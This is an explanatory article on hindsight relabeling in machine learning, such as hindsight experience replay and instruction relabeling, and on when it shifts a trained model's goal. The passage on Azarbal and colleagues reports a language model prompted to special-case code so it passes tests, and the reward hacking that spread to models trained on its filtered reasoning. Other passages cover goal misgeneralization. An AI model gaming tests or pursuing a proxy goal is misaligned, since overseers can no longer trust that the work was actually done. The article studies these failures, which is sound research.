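# Hindsight and self-generated relabeling: when it keeps a trained model's objective and when it shifts it

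## What relabeling changes, and what would count as a shift in goals

In machine learning, relabeling means training a model on an attempt under a different goal, instruction, explanation or prompt from the one that produced it. Trainers use it when successes are rare and attempts are expensive. A robot that fails a task a hundred times has still moved objects, and many of those movements would have counted as successes under another instruction. Relabeling makes these attempts usable, but it also changes what the training rewards, so the model may get better at the task its designers wanted or at whatever its failures happened to resemble.

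*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction is "put the green container in the bowl", but in one attempt the arm puts the tape in the bowl.

The trainer can discard this record and lose the robot time spent on it, or keep it as a failure, in which case its effect on training depends on the other attempts at the same instruction. Xu and colleagues build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the robot makes several attempts at one instruction and each attempt scores 1 or 0. The training signal for an attempt is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With one success in a group of eight,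 the success gets a signal of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training pushes the model toward the success and mildly away from the failures. With no successes, all eight signals are zero, so keeping the attempts as failures has the same effect as discarding them.

The remaining option is to relabel. The trainer changes the recorded instruction to "put the tape in the bowl", and the attempt now scores 1.

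### The intended objective

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action (or, for a language model, each token of text) in a given situation. A trajectory is a record of what the model saw, what it did and what resulted in one attempt. The reward is the number a trainer or a program assigns to a trajectory, here 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so the same network can act differently at the same table when the goal is "container" than when it is "tape". The commanded goal is the one the policy receives when it makes the attempt. A hindsight goal is one that someone assigns afterwards because the attempt achieved it.

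With these terms the intended objective fits on one line:

J = E[R(trajectory, g)], with g drawn from P

P is the distribution of tasks the designers care about, in the proportions they want them done. J is expected success, the probability that the policy's trajectory achieves the task g it was given, where g is drawn from P.

The mix of goals in the training data can change which policy ranks higher, even when every label is true. Suppose the designers want the container moved nine times in ten and the tape once in ten. A policy that succeeds on 20% of container commands and 90% of tape commands has J = 0.27, while one that succeeds on 60% and 30% has J = 0.57. If the training set consists of relabeled failures, and nine in ten of those involve tape, then weighting by that mixture gives the first policy 0.83 and the second 0.33.

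Relabeling also pairs a goal with behavior produced under a different goal, whereas in J the trajectory comes from the policy acting under g. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk works as a successful example of "walk to the dentist", but someone who had set out for the dentist might have walked differently. Data from a different policy or instruction are called off-policy, and a training method has to correct for the mismatch or accept some error.

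Five methods apply this idea, and each replaces something different. Hindsight experience replay replaces the goal by storing each attempt again under a goal that it did reach (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, *Hindsight Experience Replay*, 2017). Hindsight instruction relabeling replaces a language model's written instruction with one that fits its output (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, 2023). Rejection-sampling fine-tuning replaces the set of answers. The trainer samples many answers, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes. Rationalization, part of the method in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), replaces the explanation. The model writes a new explanation after seeing the correct answer, then trains as if it had not seen the answer. Prompt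 replacement takes an output sampled under one prompt, the generation prompt, and pairs it with another, the training prompt.

### Four effects and how to tell them apart

After any of these, the model behaves differently, but a single success rate shows little about how. Trainers hope the model becomes more skilled at the commanded task. To test for this, they give the trained model the original command and score it by the original standard. Xu and colleagues did this on their physical robot, where success on the green container rose from 0% to 56%.

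A rise of that kind could have more than one cause, because relabeling also gives the model a lot of extra training signal. To test whether the labels themselves matter, the trainer can keep the trajectories and their scores but shuffle the hindsight instructions among them, so that "pull the microwave door open" may be attached to a video of something else. On a simulated task, closing a microwave, Xu and colleagues got 94% success with the true labels and 0% with the shuffled ones, so the gain came from the pairing of instruction and behavior.

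Relabeling can also make an agent better at some tasks and worse at others. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent with a set of 512 goals in an adapted version of Craftax, a game of survival and crafting. Their network learned from every step with respect to every goal. It did well on hard goals but could fall behind ordinary goal-conditioned training on easy ones. The researchers' explanation is that the commanded goal only selects among the network's outputs, so the network must spread its computation over all 512 goals. An average over goals can hide this loss, but measuring success on each task, weighted by P, reveals it. The result doesn't suggest that the agent had started to pursue something else when it failed an easy goal.

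A goal shift occurs when a model pursues a different outcome under the same command. Detecting this requires a situation in which the intended outcome and the easy one are both available but differ. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built such a test for robot models. They took simulated scenes in which the models had already learned certain tasks and gave new instructions that could be carried out in the same scenes. They then counted how often the model did what the instruction asked and how often it did the old task. For π0.5, the best of the three models overall, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Someone who saw only the first figure would have attributed the failures to a lack of skill.

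Fang and colleagues went on to separate clumsiness from attraction. They removed the familiar object from one set of scenes and repeated the same commands. Average success across the three models doubled, from 20% to 40%. At least some of the skill had been there all along, and the familiar object had drawn the models away from using it. (A scene with fewer objects is also an easier scene, so the doubling probably overstates this a little. The 60% of attempts that still failed look more like missing skill.)

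These models had learned from demonstrations, so the experiment is evidence about the test, not directly about relabeling. On the standard tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with the instruction and 51.7% of the time without it. When a model can work out the task from the scene, a high score is weak evidence that it is following the command. The corresponding check in the microwave experiment favored relabeling. The relabeled examples included "put the mug inside the microwave", yet by the end of training, mug-directed behavior under "close the microwave" had dropped to 0%.

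The hardest effect to see is a change in the reasoning behind an output that stays the same. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to solve coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing the task it was meant to measure. The researchers then kept only the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning traces in this filtered set still mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. In one trace, the model has to find the smallest of three numbers. It considers a workaround for the wrong expected values, then settles on the correct logic and writes a plain, correct one-liner.

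A grader who reads only the code cannot tell an honest solution whose reasoning considered special-casing from one whose reasoning never did. A grader can find the difference by scoring the reasoning separately from the answer, then checking on fresh problems whether that reasoning carries over into answers. In this case it did. Models trained on these honest solutions, with a prompt that did not encourage special-casing, special-cased more often than before. The check on fresh problems is the stronger part of the test, because a model can reach an answer by a route its written reasoning leaves out.

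### Goal misgeneralization, and what behavior can settle

Goal misgeneralization is when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them toward the wrong end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation and that its behavior fit some other goal instead. A model that gets stuck or acts at random has lost capability, which is a different failure. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training feedback was entirely correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user supplies is already an imperfect proxy for the intended one.

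Relabeling can lead to misspecification or goal misgeneralization. If labels naming the tape dominate the training set and nobody corrects the proportions, the trainer is maximizing a poor proxy for J, which is misspecification. If instead every label is accurate but names the tape, a policy that follows the instruction scores the same as one that ignores it and grabs the tape, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar general lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

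Shah and colleagues got the same kind of failure from a language model without any further training. They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to obtain through questions. Gopher output the question "What's 6?" when the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

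In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The only reward came from reaching a coin, which they always put at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging for anyone who mixes relabeled data with examples that distinguish the intended goal from other goals.

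The agent's behavior fits both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end", because the coin always sat next to a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which eliminates the second explanation of its behavior and favors the first. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good a situation is, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Behavior alone would not have revealed this mismatch within the system.

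Behavioral tests generally rule out some explanations and leave others that nobody thought to test. The definition from Shah and colleagues allows several goals to fit the same behavior, and it does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, and that a system with the wrong goals could still behave well when that happens to be useful to it. Their own agent, a language model navigating a grid, reached its target in 98.9% of runs on grids that also contained a useless key. That success rate gave almost no sign of the agent's pull toward the key, which it picked up in 17% of those runs, with 75% of its non-optimal moves going toward the key.

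*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behavior in a new environment from behavioral data alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides what the agent does.

Choice tests are still useful, and the best recent evidence suggests that they measure fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, some in one stage and some in two. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used some of these choices to fit a score for every object, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Preferences from the first training stage also persisted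 after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal. If larger models behave similarly, ordinary training after relabeling may not remove a preference that the relabeled data created.

The choices of such an agent suggest a goal but don't settle whether the agent has it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that the known examples established misgeneralization only in behavior, without proving which goal a system had learned. It also allowed that this distinction may be misplaced, because a sufficiently capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internals. Goal shift likewise describes behavior, namely a change in the outcome a model works toward under a fixed command. A robot has shifted in this sense if it keeps reaching for the tape when the command names the container,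 even though it can handle the container well enough.

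## Hindsight experience replay: replacing the goal after a failed attempt

Hindsight experience replay (HER) trains goal-conditioned agents that rarely succeed. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns little beyond the fact that the shot missed. A person might also notice that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. HER adds a second copy of the attempt to the training data, recorded as if the net had been where the puck went.

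### The algorithm

HER is an addition to an off-policy algorithm, meaning an algorithm that can learn from another policy's data. For problems with a small set of possible actions, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. The reward is −1 for each step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a step that meets it, so a higher value means reaching the goal sooner. Each additional step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ, which was 0.98 in these experiments.

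In their first test problem, bit-flipping, the state is a row of n zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a particular row. In a three-bit example, the agent starts at 000 with a commanded goal of 111. It chooses actions based on that goal, with some random ones mixed in to explore. It flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, and ends at 010.

The training program stores these three steps in a replay buffer, a large memory of past transitions, along with the commanded goal and the rewards. It then picks a state the agent reached, here 010, and stores the same steps again with 010 as the goal and the rewards recomputed.

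| Step | Before | After | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | 010 | −1 | 0 |

Under the commanded goal every step looks equally bad. Under the hindsight goal the last step stands out. The program now draws a random batch from the buffer, with original and relabeled transitions mixed together, and moves each estimate toward a target:

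Q(s, a, g) → r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward under the goal stored with that transition, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

That maximum matters because the agent took three flips to reach 010, when flipping the second bit alone would have been enough. A method that imitated the relabeled attempt would copy the detour, but Q-learning uses the attempt only as a record of which action leads where. Once the buffer also contains the direct flip from another episode, the estimated value of that flip goes to 0, while the value of starting with the first bit settles at −1.98 (assuming the episode ends at the goal).

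The trainer has to choose the hindsight goals. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the episode, so every transition enters the buffer twice. The "future" strategy uses k random states that came after the transition in the same episode. With k = 4, each original has four relabeled copies, so 80% of the data is relabeled. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried drawing goals from anywhere in the same episode, or from the whole training run. Some later versions relabel transitions when they draw a batch rather than when they store them. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) describe HER as swapping in an achieved goal with some probability and recomputing the reward.

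### The 2017 experiments

The number of possible rows in bit-flipping doubles with each added bit, so an agent soon has almost no chance of hitting the target by luck. The Q-network alone solved the problem with up to 13 bits, or 8,192 rows. With HER, the network solved it with up to 50 bits, or more than a million billion rows. It could have visited only a tiny fraction of those rows, so it must have generalized to targets it had never reached.

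The main experiments tested a simulated robot arm with seven joints on three tasks. In pushing, the arm keeps its fingers locked and moves a box to a target on the table. In sliding, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond its reach. In pick-and-place, it grips a box and moves it to a target in the air. Because the arm's movements are continuous, the researchers replaced the Q-network with a related algorithm called DDPG, which adds a second network to output the movement. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding only. With HER and the "future" strategy, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

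These scores count success on the commanded target, which changed from episode to episode, so they are evidence about goal shift as well as skill. The sliding targets filled a square 60 cm wide, and a puck within 20 cm counted as a success, so an arm that ignored the command and always aimed for the center would score about 35%. The same strategy would score about 17% on pushing. Near-perfect success therefore almost rules out that the arm had learned to send the object to one spot regardless of the command.

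Andrychowicz and colleagues then gave the arm the same target in every episode. This is a harder case for relabeling because the hindsight goals are no longer tasks anyone wants done. HER still did much better than DDPG alone. It learned even faster when the targets varied, and they recommended training that way even when only one task matters.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tests the usual alternative, a reward that grows as the object nears the target. This reward failed on all three tasks, with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, since pushing it in the wrong direction earned less reward than doing nothing. A distance reward changes what counts as doing well, whereas HER keeps the same yes-or-no test and changes only the goal it is applied to.

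The "future" strategy worked best with k at 4 or 8, and performance fell when more relabeling pushed k above 8. The researchers attributed the drop to a shortage of original data. At k = 8, only one transition in nine still has its commanded goal.

Hindsight Experience Replay also tested the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The simulator had always supplied the exact position of the box, but the real camera system made small errors. After the policy was retrained with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials are few, but they showed that a policy trained this way could work outside the simulator.

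### Why the objective can survive

The commanded goal affects what the agent does, but not how the environment responds. A given push moves the box the same distance whatever goal the arm was given, so a recorded transition stays valid under any goal. This would fail, for example, if a person beside the table could read the command and nudged the box toward the target, because the nudge would be part of the record and relabeling would give the arm credit for it.

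The new reward is also accurate. HER needs a rule that finds a goal satisfied by a given state and a function that computes the reward for any goal. For the robot arm, both use the object's position. The function scores failures as well as successes, so two of the three relabeled steps in the table still receive a reward of −1.

The goal input is also a protection, because whatever the agent learns about reaching 010 is tied to the command "010". Packer and colleagues worked on a problem without this protection, where the agent doesn't receive the goal and has to infer it from a few attempts at the same hidden task. Giving each transition its own hindsight goal, as HER does, is bound to fail there because the agent would be inferring one task from a mixture of several. They relabeled whole batches with a single shared task instead.

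Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, turned this informal case into a theorem. HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic, if the agent can reach every target state from every starting state, and if it has some chance of trying every action. Unbiased means that the updates point, on average, toward the right values. More exactly, the average update is a gradient step that reduces

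Σ μ(s, a, g) · [Q(s, a, g) − target(s, a, g)]²

where μ is how often training uses each combination of state, action and goal. The target is the reward plus γ times the best next value, averaged over the next states that the environment could produce. Relabeling changes μ. It does not change the target.

A hindsight goal comes from later in the same trajectory, so it carries information about what happened after the action. In a deterministic environment, the state and action already fix the next state, so this information adds nothing and the learning target is correct on average. In a stochastic environment, the goal also reveals information about the random outcome, and HER overestimates the value of actions that reached the goal by chance.

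Reachability and exploration together ensure that μ gives every combination some weight. If a combination had no weight, its estimate could be very wrong and no update would correct it. Keeping some original transitions is good practice, and this part of the proof also relies on it, because the commanded goals cover the whole goal space and the achieved goals might not.

With finitely many states, the only table of values that HER leaves unchanged on average is the optimal one. An agent that acts on those values does as well as possible on every goal, so it maximizes J for any mix of tasks the designers intend. In this ideal case, the proportions in the training data don't matter.

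Unlike a table, a real network has limited capacity and training time, so it can't drive the error to zero everywhere, and μ determines where it is accurate. The drop in performance above k = 8 is consistent with this. The theorem supports using HER in simulated robotics, where the physics is usually deterministic, but the trainer still has to manage the mix of goals.

### When easy goals lead to the desired ones

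A combination with a tiny weight satisfies the theorem but may still take a very long time to learn. In practice, learning depends heavily on which goals appear in the data and when. At first the agent behaves almost at random, so its hindsight goals are whatever random behavior reaches. As it improves, it gets further and its hindsight goals get harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues called this an implicit curriculum, because nobody has to design the sequence of goals.

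Bit-flipping is a very favorable case for hindsight replay. On average, 50 random flips leave a row of 50 bits about 22 bits away from where it started, and a random target is 25 bits away. The first hindsight goals are therefore nearly as hard as the real ones.

*Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the pushing task that is harder for HER. The box starts somewhere on one line, and every target lies on a parallel line 30 cm away. HER's replay goals stayed around the starting position for many iterations. A policy can become very good at moving a box a few centimeters without getting much better at moving it 30 cm.

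They also derived a bound on how far success carries over:

value on desired tasks ≥ value on hindsight tasks − L · D

D is the least average distance one would have to move the hindsight tasks to turn them into the desired ones. The bound assumes a limit, L, on how fast the policy's value can change as a task moves. When D is small, a policy that does well on hindsight goals is guaranteed to do nearly as well on the desired ones, but the guarantee is useless when D is large, even if the agent has become skilled near its starting point.

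Their remedy changes the commands as well as the labels. The program picks previously reached states that are near a desired target and that the current policy can reach fairly well, then uses them as commands in the next round. The goals then moved steadily toward the target line. The method clearly beat HER on four of eight robot tasks and roughly matched it on the rest, which were too easy or too hard to show a difference.

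Ren and colleagues gave HER an idealized source of medium-difficulty goals, but their own method still performed much better, presumably because a moderately difficult goal can lie in the wrong direction. They also found that, with a fixed wall on the table, measuring distance along the path around the wall worked much better than measuring straight through it.

An early sign of the same problem appeared in the pick-and-place task in 2017. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train a policy with targets that were always in the air until they started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. They don't explain why, but a random arm rarely lifts a box, so nearly all its hindsight goals would be on the table, and the policy would learn little from them about reaching targets in the air.

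A trainer can also use the structure of the desired goal to keep the curriculum pointed at it. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, did this for planning problems such as stacking blocks, where a goal is a list of facts like "a is on b" and "b is on c". They compared three ways to relabel:

- The full state becomes the goal, including the position of every block that nobody asked about.
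- The goal becomes the largest part of the original list that the agent achieved, such as the bottom half of the requested tower.
- The goal becomes a structure of the same shape made from other blocks, so a tower of d, e and f can stand in for one of a, b and c.

Relabeling with the full state is closest to the original HER. The other two versions did better, and learned general policies on large problems by working up from small goals to bigger ones. Relabeling with partial goals adds nothing if the original goal is a single fact, because it has no smaller part to achieve. Using other blocks avoids this, but two separate pairs of blocks contain as many "on" facts as a tower of three, so the program only accepts pieces that stay connected. All the problems were deterministic, so they met the theorem's main condition.

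These methods bring the hindsight goals closer to the desired goal. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) go further and change how the agent acts when given the desired goal. They argue that relabeling alone leaves much of the collected experience unused. If no attempt has reached the desired goal from a given state, the relabeled successes contain no action to copy there for that goal. Their method therefore adds a term that pulls the policy for the desired goal toward the actions it would take for goals it has already visited. They report better results than earlier methods on navigation and manipulation tasks.

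This gives up some of HER's protection. In HER, what the agent learns about an achieved goal applies only to that goal, except where the network generalizes. The extra term deliberately applies it to the commanded goal too. On its own, that term would teach the agent to head for familiar places whatever the command, and only the part of the objective that rewards reaching the commanded goal counteracts this. The method assumes that familiar places lie on the way to the commanded goal.

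When HER's curriculum stalls, the most natural explanation is that the arm lacks skill because the data contain too little about the desired goals. But Ren and colleagues measured only success rates, so their results don't show whether the arm also drifted toward its old goals when given a distant one. Finding out would require a choice test like the one Fang and colleagues ran on robot models.

### When one state satisfies many goals

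HER assumes that each state achieves one particular goal. This is reasonable when the goal is a box's position, but less so in the adapted Craftax of Matthews and colleagues, where a single moment can satisfy "have a stone pickaxe", "have five pieces of wood" and "stand to the left of a furnace". The trainer then has to choose among several goals the agent did achieve, and the choice affects what the agent learns. The best HER setting they compared relabeled each stretch of experience twice, once with a goal the agent had achieved and once with a random goal, which usually provides an example of failure.

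Learning Everything all at Once (LEO) avoids choosing which goals to relabel with by updating its values for every goal on each transition. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes in a state and a goal and outputs a value for each action. LEO takes in only the state and outputs a value for every action under every goal, with 512 goals in the full game. It ran about a third slower than learning about one goal at a time, but relabeling each transition 512 times would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

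LEO also changes how goals are paired with transitions, although Matthews and colleagues don't present it this way. HER picks goals because the agent reached them, which is why Blier and Ollivier needed determinism. LEO pairs every transition with every goal, achieved or not, so the pairing can't carry information about the outcome.

The results depended on the number of goals. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse than a Q-learning baseline with HER, and an ordinary method that learned only from the commanded goal also did well. On the full game, LEO was clearly ahead. Both ordinary baselines did poorly, and HER helped only a little. Most attempts on the full game never reach their commanded goal, but LEO can still learn from them.

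To test whether LEO did worse on easy goals because it spread its computation over 512 goals, the researchers trained a second, ordinary network alongside it on the same data. Unlike LEO, this network takes the goal as an input. The agent chose actions by combining the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. The combined system kept the gains on hard goals and recovered the losses on easy ones.

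The task of collecting coal shows how the pair works. An ordinary network trained alone never learned to do it. In the combined system, LEO learned early to collect coal, badly but well enough to succeed sometimes under the command "collect coal". The ordinary network learned from those successes and became much better at the task than LEO. This fits the idea that LEO had too many goals to learn each one well, though a network that takes the goal as an input might also have helped if relabeling had turned the agent toward other goals.

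Easy goals also helped with harder ones. Matthews and colleagues retrained their agents on random subsets of the goals that always included "make a stone pickaxe". As the subsets grew, the baseline that learned only from the commanded goal did worse on most goals but better on the pickaxe, probably because goals such as gathering wood and stone took the agent to places it needed to go to make one. The agent also needed goals it could reach. In the main experiments, the program only commanded goals that had occurred at least once, and without this rule every method did much worse on the full game.

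The main metric in these experiments is average success over all the goals, weighted equally. This is a slightly odd choice of P, because holding one sapling, two saplings and so on up to nine count as nine separate goals, while getting a first diamond counts as one. The combined system succeeded at each sapling goal at least 98% of the time and at the diamond goal about 1% of the time, so someone who wanted diamonds would learn very little from the average.

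## Random outcomes: why relabeling overrates risky actions

Hindsight experience replay learns correct values on average when the same action in the same state always has the same result. Wind, traffic and slippery floors break this condition. The agent then tends to overrate actions that reached a goal by luck, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut to its charging dock across a patch of ice, and it gets stuck half the time. The training program relabels each attempt with the place where the robot ended up, so a successful crossing gets the goal "dock" and a failed one gets the goal "ice patch". Every relabeled example of "dock" is therefore a success. The failures stay in the data, but their relabeled copies don't count against the shortcut when the goal is the dock.

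In *USHER*, Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias, which means judging a risk only by the cases that survived it. They write that in practice HER tends to "run red lights", which it literally did in one of their experiments.

### The size of the error

P(s′ | s, a) is the true chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Training for a goal g uses only the transitions labeled g, and among those s′ turns up with a different frequency:

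P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

This is Bayes' rule. P(g | s′) is the chance that the program attaches the label g when the next state is s′, and P(g | s, a) is the chance given only the current state s and action a. The version in Schramm and colleagues also conditions on the commanded goal and the number of steps left. The fraction on the right is the bias ratio. It equals 1 for a commanded goal, because the trainer picks that goal before the attempt, so the outcome can't affect it. It also equals 1 in a deterministic environment, where s and a allow only one next state. Otherwise, the ratio is above 1 for next states that make g more likely to become the label and below 1 for those that make it less likely.

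A hindsight goal can carry information about whether the robot gets stuck, because the program chooses that goal by looking at what happened. This isn't true of a commanded goal, since the ice doesn't respond to the robot's command. The difference is easy to miss, and Schramm and colleagues believe that an earlier correction for hindsight bias, by Bai and colleagues, failed because it overlooked this difference.

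To put numbers on the ice example, let the robot earn 1 for reaching the dock, with a discount of 0.9 for each step after the first. The shortcut takes one step and works with probability p = 0.5, so it is worth 0.5. A dry route always reaches the dock on the third step and is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The robot should take the dry route. Now suppose the program stores k = 4 relabeled copies of each original transition. Ten crossings produce these examples with the label "dock":

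| | Robot reaches the dock | Robot gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Original copies | 5 | 5 |
| Relabeled copies | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 5 |

The shortcut appears to work 25 times in 30, so its estimated value is 0.83. In general, the estimate is p(1 + k)/(1 + kp). The dry route involves no chance, so its estimate stays at the correct value of 0.81. The robot therefore chooses the icy shortcut every time and reaches the dock half as often as it could. With k = 3, the shortcut's estimate would have been 0.80 and the robot would have stayed on the dry route. With k = 8, the shortcut's estimate would have been 0.90.

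The calculation makes simplifying assumptions. The dock is the commanded goal in every crossing. Each attempt ends when the robot arrives or gets stuck, so all four hindsight goals are the same. There are finitely many goals, so a hindsight goal can match the command exactly. The learner has plenty of data and keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state, action and goal.

The size of the error depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If the robot carried on after reaching the dock, some hindsight goals would be later places and the error would be smaller. If only one crossing in ten had the dock as its command, the error would be larger. Under the other commands, successful crossings would still be labeled "dock" but failed ones never would, which would raise the estimate to 0.98. This case is closer to how people use HER, which normally trains on many goals at once.

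Blier and Ollivier proved that the error can ruin a policy completely. They take any environment with finitely many states and several goals, and add a "freeze" action that sends the agent to a random state and holds it there for good. They show that whatever values HER's estimates settle on, they overrate freezing for every goal and from every state where the agent isn't already frozen. In their experiments, the agent also learned to freeze every time.

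With 100 states, a freeze lands on the commanded goal 1% of the time. But HER also stores each freeze as a successful way of reaching whatever state it landed on. If the commands cover all the states evenly and k = 4 (four relabeled copies for each original), then about 80% of the freezes labeled with a given goal did land on it.

### Correcting the estimate

The direct fix is importance weighting, which divides by the bias ratio. In the ice example, each successful crossing labeled "dock" gets a weight of 0.6 and each failed one a weight of 3. The 25 successes then have a total weight of 15, as do the 5 failures, so the estimate returns to 0.5.

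A trainer doesn't know the ratio in advance, so USHER trains a network to estimate how likely each goal is to come up in hindsight. A failure can also make a goal unreachable. No relabeled copy of that failure will then have that goal, so there is no example to give extra weight to. USHER therefore also uses some goals drawn at random from the whole goal space, which are paired with failures and successes alike.

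USHER also gives the network two goals, one for acting and one for scoring. The network can then estimate, for instance, how likely the robot is to end up on the ice patch while it acts on the command "dock". Only the scoring goal comes from hindsight. Because the acting goal stays fixed, the network can learn where the policy tends to end up, which USHER needs to know to compute the weights. When the robot chooses an action, USHER sets both goals to the command.

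When goals are continuous, such as positions on a floor, this separation removes much of the error by itself. A hindsight goal almost never matches the command exactly, so the estimates for matching goals come only from original copies. Schramm and colleagues proved that the learning target is then correct even without weights. They still used weights because a neural network generalizes between nearby goals, which can spread the error to the estimates for matching goals.

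With the correction, USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER, although simulation usually took up most of the training time in these experiments. Large weights on rare failures also make training noisier. To limit this, Schramm and colleagues clipped the weights, and got the best performance with a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3. Clipping leaves some of the bias in place. In the ice example, it would give an estimate of 0.75, which is still far too high but low enough for the robot to take the dry route.

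Blier and Ollivier's alternative draws goals independently of the attempt and calculates the effect of reaching a goal directly, without waiting for a sample that happens to reach it. It is unbiased in random environments, but its updates vary more than HER's and it is less efficient in deterministic ones.

### What happened in experiments

Schramm and colleagues first compared the methods in a small maze where the short route to the goal had a 75% chance of disabling the robot. HER learned to take the short route. Ordinary Q-learning and USHER learned to take the longer, safe route, and their value estimates quickly approached the correct ones. HER used k = 8, which would make a 25% chance of getting through look like 75% if the assumptions of the ice example held in this maze.

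In the traffic experiment, a simulated car had to pass a light that was green for one second, yellow for one and red for four. The car trained with HER drove through the red light, and the one trained with USHER waited.

Another experiment added random noise to the actions of a car steering around walls. HER performed well when the noise was low but overestimated its results more and more as the noise increased. USHER overestimated much less. Inflated values can also have other causes. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) distinguishes hindsight bias from over-optimism in the learning algorithm and from errors due to off-policy data, and studies only deterministic environments to exclude hindsight bias. Those other errors can occur without randomness in the environment, so an overestimate that grows with the noise points to hindsight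 bias.

The error also lowered success rates on harder tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. USHER succeeded in 75% of attempts and HER in 55%, averaged over five training runs each. USHER underestimated its own results on this task, probably because the wind stayed the same throughout an attempt but wasn't part of the recorded state. Its proof assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next.

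The last robot had to drive to a goal by a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, USHER succeeded nearly every time and HER about half the time. When it met the obstacle, the HER robot drove into it repeatedly, while the USHER robot hit it once and went around. On a physical robot, USHER succeeded 6 times out of 10 and HER 4 times out of 10, which is too small a difference to mean much. The physical robot also couldn't react to what it met, because it only replayed action sequences from the simulator.

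On the deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER matched HER. So a trainer who isn't sure how random an environment is would lose little performance by using the correction, though it takes extra computation.

### Asking for a high return

Luck causes a similar problem in methods that don't estimate values. A Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a neural network that learns to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the return, the total reward the agent went on to collect. When given a high target return, the network outputs the kind of action that usually came before a high return. The return is a hindsight label, and it can reflect luck as well as good decisions.

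*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a three-action game. The safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average overall. The training data contain each action equally often, so among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. An agent that imitates those attempts when asked for a return of 1 also gambles a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17.

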